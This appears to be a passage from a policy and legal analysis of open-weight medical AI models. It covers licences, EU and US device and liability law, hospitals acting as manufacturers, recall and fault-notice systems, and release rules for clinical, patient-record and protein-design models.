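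Databricks, a data company that resells access to Google's models, also prohibits clinical uses but allows non-clinical research and scheduling. It can suspend customers on suspicion alone and bars them from publishing benchmark results. A company that wants to build a certified clinical tool therefore has a clearer right to use Google's free MedGemma than to use the stronger models Google offers on these terms.

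OpenAI allows clinical use within limits. The healthcare contract that OpenAI (2024) offered business customers requires them to test the service for accuracy in their own setting and to let only suitably licensed or qualified people use it for health-care work. It states that OpenAI does not intend the service for use as a medical device. In its *Service Terms*, OpenAI tells clinicians using ChatGPT for Healthcare not to rely primarily or solely on the output, and not to use the service to analyse medical images, heart traces or genomic sequences. These limits closely match the first and fourth conditions of the American exemption, so they presumably also help OpenAI stay outside device law.

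The 2024 contract caps OpenAI's total liability at $1 million or three times the customer's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A hospital that had paid $600,000 could recover at most $1.8 million, no matter how many patients an error harmed. The cap doesn't limit what those patients can claim from the hospital.

OpenAI's *Usage Policies* prohibit tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such rules as a way for developers to shift liability to users. That description seems fair, since OpenAI also encourages people to connect their medical records to ChatGPT. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of their consumer health products.

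### What a licence can achieve

Google's licence reserves a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but Google can't reach a copy on an offline phone. It might learn of a violation only from a regulator, a journalist or a lawsuit.

Even then, Google may struggle to enforce the licence. It requires each distributor to bind recipients to its terms, but if one distributor ignores this duty, anyone who copies the weights from them may never have agreed to those terms. Courts have also not settled whether copyright protects model weights.

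The licence works better on companies that want to sell to hospitals. A hospital's lawyers will probably ask whether the Munich company had the right to use the model, and an investor may ask too. Google can also sue a company it can identify, but the licence does little to stop anonymous misuse.

### Europe's lighter rules for open models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the products that companies build with them. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation or give information to those companies.

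That exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token. LingSante-3.1-flash has 25 billion active parameters, so Ant would have had to train it on about 67 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. That is unusually many, so the model is probably exempt. However, the European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

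MedGemma's position is less clear because Google restricts how people can use it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, an open-source licence can include proportionate safety restrictions. But Google also has the right to make users delete the model when Google might otherwise become a device manufacturer, which looks more like protection for Google than for the public.

The Munich company is very unlikely to become the provider of a new general-purpose model by fine-tuning MedGemma, because the guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original. A fine-tuning run like EPFL's uses far less.

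But the company can't use the open-source exemption for its finished product. The AI Act treats AI as "high-risk" if it is a medical device that needs outside certification, and the Act's exemption for free and open-source AI systems doesn't cover high-risk ones. The company will have to meet the Act's requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight as well as those of device law.

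Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the EU's high-risk requirements for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

Manufacturers can keep selling a type of device that was already on the market before the new deadline if they don't significantly change its design. The Commission may also limit AI Act requirements where device law already imposes similar ones, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. The Munich company still needs its certificate under the Medical Device Regulation today, regardless of these provisions.

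### Who pays when a patient is hurt

A manufacturer may still have to pay for harm caused by a certified product. A new EU directive applies to defective products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that the damage can include psychological harm.

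The directive, in the text reproduced by Lexaris, settles an old argument by treating software as a product, whether people install it or use it through the cloud. It also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The Munich company can't use its contract with the hospital to avoid liability because, as the law firm Reed Smith points out, the directive bars companies from excluding or limiting their liability to injured people.

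Google might have a defence, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* (2024) adds that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial. Google doesn't charge for MedGemma, but it sells cloud services for running it, and Ant sells API access to LingSante. Courts will have to decide whether a free download that brings in paying customers is a commercial activity. They may also doubt that MedGemma is free and open-source software, given the restrictions in its licence.

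If the exemption applied, the patient could still claim from the Munich company, even for a fault in the free model inside its product. If the exemption didn't apply, the patient might also be able to claim from Google as the maker of a defective component. Google's disclaimer wouldn't defeat that claim, but Google could then try to recover the money from the company under the indemnity.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect arose after it put the product on the market. As heise online's *EU directive* explains, that defence is weaker while the manufacturer can still supply updates, because the product is then still under its control. A company that hosts a model clearly has this control, but the developer of a downloaded model largely lacks it and can therefore argue more strongly that someone else is responsible for later faults.

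Patients may have to wait to benefit fully from the new rules. About a third of EU countries had published draft laws by June 2026, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so some will probably miss the deadline. In countries that do, patients generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Copies of MedGemma 2 and LingSante that Google and Ant supplied before 9 December also fall under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software was a product.

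American courts are still deciding who is responsible when an AI model causes harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. That November, plaintiffs filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, with claims including wrongful death, negligence and product liability, according to Hooper Lundy's *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice*. These cases all concern hosted services, so they may not help someone harmed by an open-weight model.

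### Britain and China

Britain also defines medical devices by intended purpose. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI note-taking tools, a tool that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device. This is stricter than the American approach to administrative software. British product liability law dates from 1987 and doesn't clearly cover downloaded software.

China's device regulator looks at a product's intended use, the data it processes and how much it guides a doctor's decision. Separate rules for online care forbid AI from replacing the doctor or automatically generating prescriptions. A Chinese patient injured by a defective medical device can claim from either the manufacturer or the hospital. A hospital that pays can recover the money from the manufacturer if the manufacturer was at fault, but a hospital that installed a free model that was not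 part of a certified product might have nobody to recover from.

### Do open models escape responsibility?

In the Munich example, the company has the same duties to regulators and patients as it would if it had built the tool on a hosted model. Critics sometimes argue that nobody is responsible for a downloaded model, but the company is responsible in this case. The European exemptions help the original developer and do not cover a commercial medical product.

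The critics have a stronger case when no such company exists or it can't pay. A patient might run MedGemma on a laptop and follow its advice, or use a website whose owner disappears. Google would then be the only party with much money, and a court might find that Google supplied no medical product. With ChatGPT, the patient at least knows which company ran the service, even if the terms of use make it hard to sue.

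Open weights could also help a patient prove a case. An expert who knows the version and settings can run the same model on the same notes and see whether it repeats the error. With a hosted model, the developer may have retired the version by the time the case reaches court. The new directive should reduce this disadvantage in Europe, because it lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses.

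### Does device law make the form of release irrelevant?

Supporters of open weights can argue that how a company obtained its model shouldn't matter, because regulators approve products. They are right about whether a tool needs certification. An X-ray reader has to meet the same safety standard whether it uses MedGemma or a hosted model.

The form of release still affects how easily a company can meet that standard. The terms of some hosted models forbid the product. Where the terms allow it, the company has to show that patients will get the version it tested. A developer that changes a hosted model without notice can undermine the evidence behind the certificate. A significant change could also end the AI Act's allowance for devices already on the market. Fixed weights avoid this problem, but the company still has to control changes to its own software.

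A developer that hosts its model may be better placed to help a device manufacturer with documentation. The manufacturer needs to know about the model's training, limits and known faults, and a large developer can provide confidential documents under a contract. Someone who downloads LingSante gets only what Ant chose to publish. Ant's exemption under the AI Act makes this worse, because it lets Ant withhold the kind of information a device manufacturer needs.

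### The hospital as manufacturer

A hospital that downloads a model and fine-tunes it to suggest treatments for its own patients is itself responsible for the resulting device. Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, it can make and use the device without a notified body's certificate, but it must meet the regulation's general safety requirements. It must also run a quality system, publish a declaration about the device, review experience from its use, and explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

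That last condition will become harder to meet as companies certify more products. Saving money wouldn't be a good enough reason, but a lack of tools that work in the local language or on a rare disease might be.

The hospital also may not transfer the device to another legal entity. If it gave its fine-tuned model to a neighbouring hospital for treating patients, it would lose the exemption. Sharing the work of adapting an open model is one of the main benefits that supporters hope for, and this rule makes it harder. Hospitals could instead share their test cases and training methods, with each hospital making and documenting its own version.

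A hospital that modifies a certified product takes on a different risk. If it fine-tuned the Munich company's tool after buying it, and the change could affect safety, the hospital would take over the manufacturer's duties for the altered version. The company could then argue that the hospital had caused the defect.

A hospital that makes a device only for its own patients may still face product liability. In *Veedfald* (2001), a defective fluid made in a Danish hospital pharmacy ruined a donated kidney before surgeons could transplant it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the hospital's owner could be liable as a producer even though it had never sold the fluid and the patient had paid nothing. The case arose under the 1985 product liability directive and concerned a physical product, but the EU now counts software as a product, so a court could apply the same reasoning to a hospital's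 own AI tool.

American law gives hospitals less guidance. FDA rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they alter devices solely for use in their own practice, but the exemption doesn't clearly cover a hospital with thousands of staff. A text-based tool that meets the four conditions for decision support isn't legally a device, so the registration question doesn't arise. A hospital that fine-tunes MedGemma to read its own X-rays doesn't qualify for that exclusion and should ask the FDA before relying on the tool. Patients could sue for negligence whether or not the tool is a device, and the hospital would need records showing what it changed, how it tested the result and who approved it.

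## Choosing release rules for different kinds of medical model

Device law applies once somebody offers or uses a tool for treating patients. It doesn't determine whether a developer should publish a model's weights or whether a funder should require it. Both have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and the right choice depends on the training data and on what the model can do.

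### Six instruments

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a small group, watches what goes wrong and then widens access. OpenAI did this with GPT-Rosalind. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale published the weights of its smallest ESM3 protein model, with 1.4 billion parameters, for non-commercial use, and offered larger ones, up to 98 billion, only through its own service. Only the developer enforces the stages, and researchers outside the early groups have to wait. A stage is of little use unless the developer has decided beforehand which results would rule out wider access.

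Testing before release means trying to make the model do harm, including after fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The developer usually decides what to test and whether the results are good enough. A large company can afford the testing, but a university group with a new protein model may not know anyone qualified to do it. A public body could offer such groups free testing.

A secure research environment is a computer system where approved researchers can analyse data or run a model but can't copy either. Staff check results before releasing them. In England's OpenSAFELY, researchers write code using dummy data, the system runs it on family doctors' records, and a public log lists every run. NHS England kept Foresight in a similar environment. The data holder enforces the rules, and researchers face delays and software restrictions. Under the European Health Data Space, a regulation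 whose research rules mostly apply from March 2029, researchers may take only non-personal data out of such an environment. They could therefore take out a model trained there only if its weights count as anonymous.

A public register lists models, their versions and their known faults. Clinical trial registration shows how to get people to use one. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would not publish trials unless researchers had registered them at the start, and registrations rose sharply. Filling in an entry takes a researcher a few hours. Hugging Face already lists most open medical models, but it doesn't require developers to report faults.

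Governments can also fund open models. About 1,000 academic volunteers and the company Hugging Face built BLOOM, a general language model, with French government funding and about $7 million of computing. In medicine, the best example is EPFL's fully open model, which is based on Apertus, a general model developed by Swiss public institutions. The funder can make open release a condition of the contract. Researchers get the model free, but somebody has to keep paying for corrections after the project ends.

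Finally, a funder can attach conditions to research grants. In 1996, the Human Genome Project's main laboratories agreed to post new DNA sequences publicly within 24 hours. NIH, by contrast, bars grant-holders from sharing generative models trained on its restricted genetic data. These conditions can be strict because a university that breaks them may lose its funding, but they don't bind a company that needs no grant. They can also change with the government. A 2024 US policy required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and a year later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

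| Instrument | Harm it mainly reduces | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Faults and misuse that only appear in real use | Yes, until a stage at which the public gets the weights |
| Tests before release | Publication of a model whose dangers nobody has measured | A decision to withhold, yes; a decision to publish, no |
| Secure research environment | Leaks of patient data through the weights | Yes; the data holder can close access, or release the weights later |
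| Register with fault notices | Continued use of a faulty version | The developer can correct a notice, but the faulty copies remain |
| Publicly funded open model | Dependence on a few companies | Funding can stop; published weights stay public |
| Grant conditions | Secrecy or leaks, depending on the condition | Yes for new grants; not for weights already published |

### What official bodies have recommended

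In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) advised the federal government to monitor powerful open-weight models but not to restrict those then available. It had found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It wanted officials to track warning signs, set thresholds for acting on them, and be ready to limit access to a model or, for biological risks, to physical materials.

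The Trump administration was at first more enthusiastic about open-weight models. In August 2025 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the United States should export them rather than ban them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that by July 2026, because of concerns about China, a senior official was not ruling out action on open models.

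The administration showed companies its review framework that August. It invites them to submit closed models to the government before release. It excludes open models and states that it doesn't restrict them once released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials also told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Under the August version, Google could have submitted a new Gemini model for review, but not MedGemma.

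China's position is also less settled than it looks. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source and to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. Hospitals that plan to rely on future versions of LingSante should allow for a change in policy.

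The World Health Organization (WHO) calls the role of open-source models in reducing the known risks "uncertain" in *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, its January 2024 guidance on large models that handle several kinds of data. WHO expects open-source models to help small firms and charities build tools cheaply, but warns that people can attack and misuse the models. It also assumes that outsiders can inspect the models' data, which isn't true of MedGemma or LingSante.

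WHO wants governments to require that models built with public money be widely accessible, as many already do for research papers. It also wants governments to support open-source work in public facilities "under controlled conditions". A publicly funded model trained on exam questions can follow both recommendations, but one trained on patients' records may not be able to.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a primer on open weights in August 2025. OECD's *AI openness*, a summary by its contributors, recommends that governments consider a release's marginal risks and benefits, but not only those, because people may slowly come to tolerate more harm.

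In May 2026, G7 digital ministers agreed on four voluntary labels for open models. MedGemma would be labelled "Weights Available AI" because Google restricts its use, and LingSante would probably be "Open Weights AI". EPFL's model comes closest to the top label, "Open Source AI with Open Data", though the research-use licence on its dataset may disqualify it. Clearer labels would help hospitals know what they are getting, but they don't help developers choose which kind of release to make. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of policy in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for that decision and proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

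### When a fault turns up in downloaded weights

Suppose a hospital finds that a downloaded model recommends too high a dose for children with kidney disease. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it doesn't know who holds the old one. The hospital can add a filter or fine-tune its own copy. Nobel and colleagues point out that open-weight models are harder to repair than open-source software, where an outsider can often trace a bug to its cause and send the developer a correction. If the fault comes from the training data or the model's basic design, someone with only the weights usually has to wait for the developer. With a fully open model, a university could at least look for the cause and retrain the model.

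Legal requests can get some copies of a model taken down. NTIA noted that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose owners a developer or government can contact. Many users of LingSante will probably rent such servers because the model is so large. The smallest MedGemma 2 model runs offline on a phone, which makes it the easiest version for a poor clinic to use but also the hardest to correct.

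Medicines and devices have had recall systems for decades:

| | Medicine | Physical device | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the maker finds copies | Batch numbers and wholesalers' records | Serial numbers and sales records | Download accounts at best; none for copies people pass on |
| Usual remedy | Return or destroy the batch | Return, repair on site, or a warning | Stop using the version, add a filter, or install a new one |
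| Who can force action | Medicines regulator | Device regulator | Device regulator, but only for medical products built on the weights |
| What happens to missed copies | They expire | They eventually wear out | They keep working |

Device recalls are the closer comparison, because many leave the device in place. In 2017 Abbott issued a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Patients had to visit a clinic to get it, and doctors had to weigh the benefit against a small risk that the update would go wrong. A hospital that receives corrected weights faces a similar decision, since the new version may have faults of its own.

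Finding the owners of a recalled product can be difficult even when it is hardware. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and be inhaled. Nine months later, the FDA decided that the company had not notified people adequately and ordered it to do more. Philips had serial numbers and a network of suppliers to help it trace owners, while the developer of a free, downloadable model has much less information about who is using it.

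A good notice system could remove most of the disadvantage of public weights, assuming that people find faults equally fast in hosted and open-weight models and act on the notices. As a rough example, suppose doctors use a model for a million consultations a month and a fault affects one in 10,000, producing 100 faulty answers a month. If the developer hosts the model and corrects it after a month, the total is 100. If the weights are public and notices reach 60% of use, the other 40% produces another 440 faulty answers over the rest of the year, for a total of 540. If notices reach 95%, the total is 155.

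Such a system would need at least the following:

1. An exact identity for each version. Software can compute a short fingerprint from the weights file, and any change to the file produces a different fingerprint.
2. A record of which models came from which. A compressed or fine-tuned copy has a new fingerprint but may have inherited the fault.
3. A contact at each hospital or company that uses the model for patients. Most would probably register voluntarily, and regulators could require it from manufacturers of certified products.
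4. Somewhere to report suspected faults, with staff who can confirm them and grade their severity. The FDA already puts recalls into three classes by how likely and how serious the harm is.
5. Test cases attached to each notice, so that someone with a derivative can check it in a few minutes.
6. A time limit on clinical use without checking for notices. A clinic's software could warn the doctor if it had not contacted the register for 30 days, which would work even on a phone that is usually offline.

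Developers have little reason to pay for this, and some may not want a public list of their models' faults. A device regulator would be a sensible host, because manufacturers already have to report serious incidents to it. It could also demand action from anyone selling a product built on the faulty weights.

Notices help only when the person holding the model wants it to work safely. Someone who downloaded a biology model to make a weapon would keep a version with weak safeguards, and a public notice might show them which version to look for. This is largely why the three cases below call for different release rules.

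### A clinical assistant trained on public text

If a university wanted to offer hospitals a model like EPFL's, supporters of open weights would publish the weights, data and code. They should change their minds if clinics running their own copies turned out to harm more patients than clinics using a hosted version, for instance by ignoring corrections.

Those who favour hosting would keep the model on the university's servers until a clinical trial had finished. They ought to accept its release if the trial shows that clinics do as well with their own copies as with the hosted model, or if there is evidence that the developer's filters and monitors catch few of the important errors.

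Advocates of vetting have the fewest objections here, because the training data contains no patient records and the model probably gives a malicious user nothing that general open models don't already provide. They would object if a fine-tuned copy did clearly better at hazardous biology than existing open models.

The university should publish everything after running that biology test and entering the model in a register. The most likely harm is bad medical advice, and most of those who could prevent it are hospitals and manufacturers that want to. If the university wanted to offer the assistant directly to patients, hosting would be better for that service, because patients can't be expected to read fault notices.

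### A model trained on millions of patient records

Foresight is an example of a model trained on patient records, in this case from about 57 million people. Supporters of open weights would want hospitals to have the model once it passed tests for memorisation, so that the hospitals could check it on their own patients. They should accept tighter control if those tests recovered diagnoses, even for only a few unusual patients. Supporters of hosting would keep the model with the data holder and let hospitals send it questions. They could agree to release the weights if a method such as differential privacy gave a strong privacy guarantee without making the predictions much worse.

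Advocates of vetting would let approved researchers download the weights, as PhysioNet does with some models. If one approved user leaked a copy, that would be a strong reason to stop allowing downloads, since nobody could retrieve the leaked copy.

On present evidence, the model should stay in a secure research environment. The tests so far are encouraging for models trained on coded records, but a very low rate of leakage can still affect many people. If the model exposed one person in 100,000, it would expose 570 of the 57 million. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher, testers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen people and find no leak. A program could run these checks inside the environment and test patients with rare diseases separately, because an average would hide their rate of leakage.

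The data holder should let independent researchers run these tests and publish the results, including unflattering ones. Hospitals would lose some convenience, and a few useful tools would arrive later. But the data holder can still release the weights next year if the results are good, whereas no one can make a patient's leaked HIV diagnosis private again. Before choosing any form of release, the data holder also has to settle whether it may train on the records at all.

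### A biology model that can design proteins or genomes

Biological design models are too varied for one release rule. A model that improves enzymes for detergent needs no special controls, while one that can redesign parts of a virus that infects people might need them.

Many capable models are already public. According to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open, so about 14% of the leading tools are both open and high-risk. Only 3% of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards, so leaving safeguards to developers has not worked well.

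Supporters of open weights would publish a new model trained without data on dangerous viruses. They should reconsider if skilled biologists could use it to complete harmless stand-in tasks that they failed with the best existing open tools. Supporters of hosting would offer the model through a service that logs and screens requests. Their case would fail if an equally capable model became free to download. Supporters of vetting would give the complete model to approved laboratories. They should abandon this approach if rejected applicants could easily get the same help elsewhere, or if the approval process kept out most of the people working on vaccines and outbreaks.

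The developer should run the stand-in tasks first. If the new model does no better than existing open tools, the developer may as well publish it, because withholding it would inconvenience honest researchers and protect almost nobody. If it does much better at tasks related to human viruses, the developer should publish a version without that ability and give the complete one only to vetted laboratories. The OECD summary warns that small repeated gains need a separate check, so governments should also set a fixed level of ability above which nobody publishes a model, even if it adds little to the previous release.

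The developer should review the restriction about every six months, since rivals to restricted models such as AlphaFold 3 appeared within two to eight months. Governments may have to write the testing requirement into law, because a grant condition would cover a university laboratory but not a privately funded company. Governments should also require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, which would still offer some protection if the complete model leaked.
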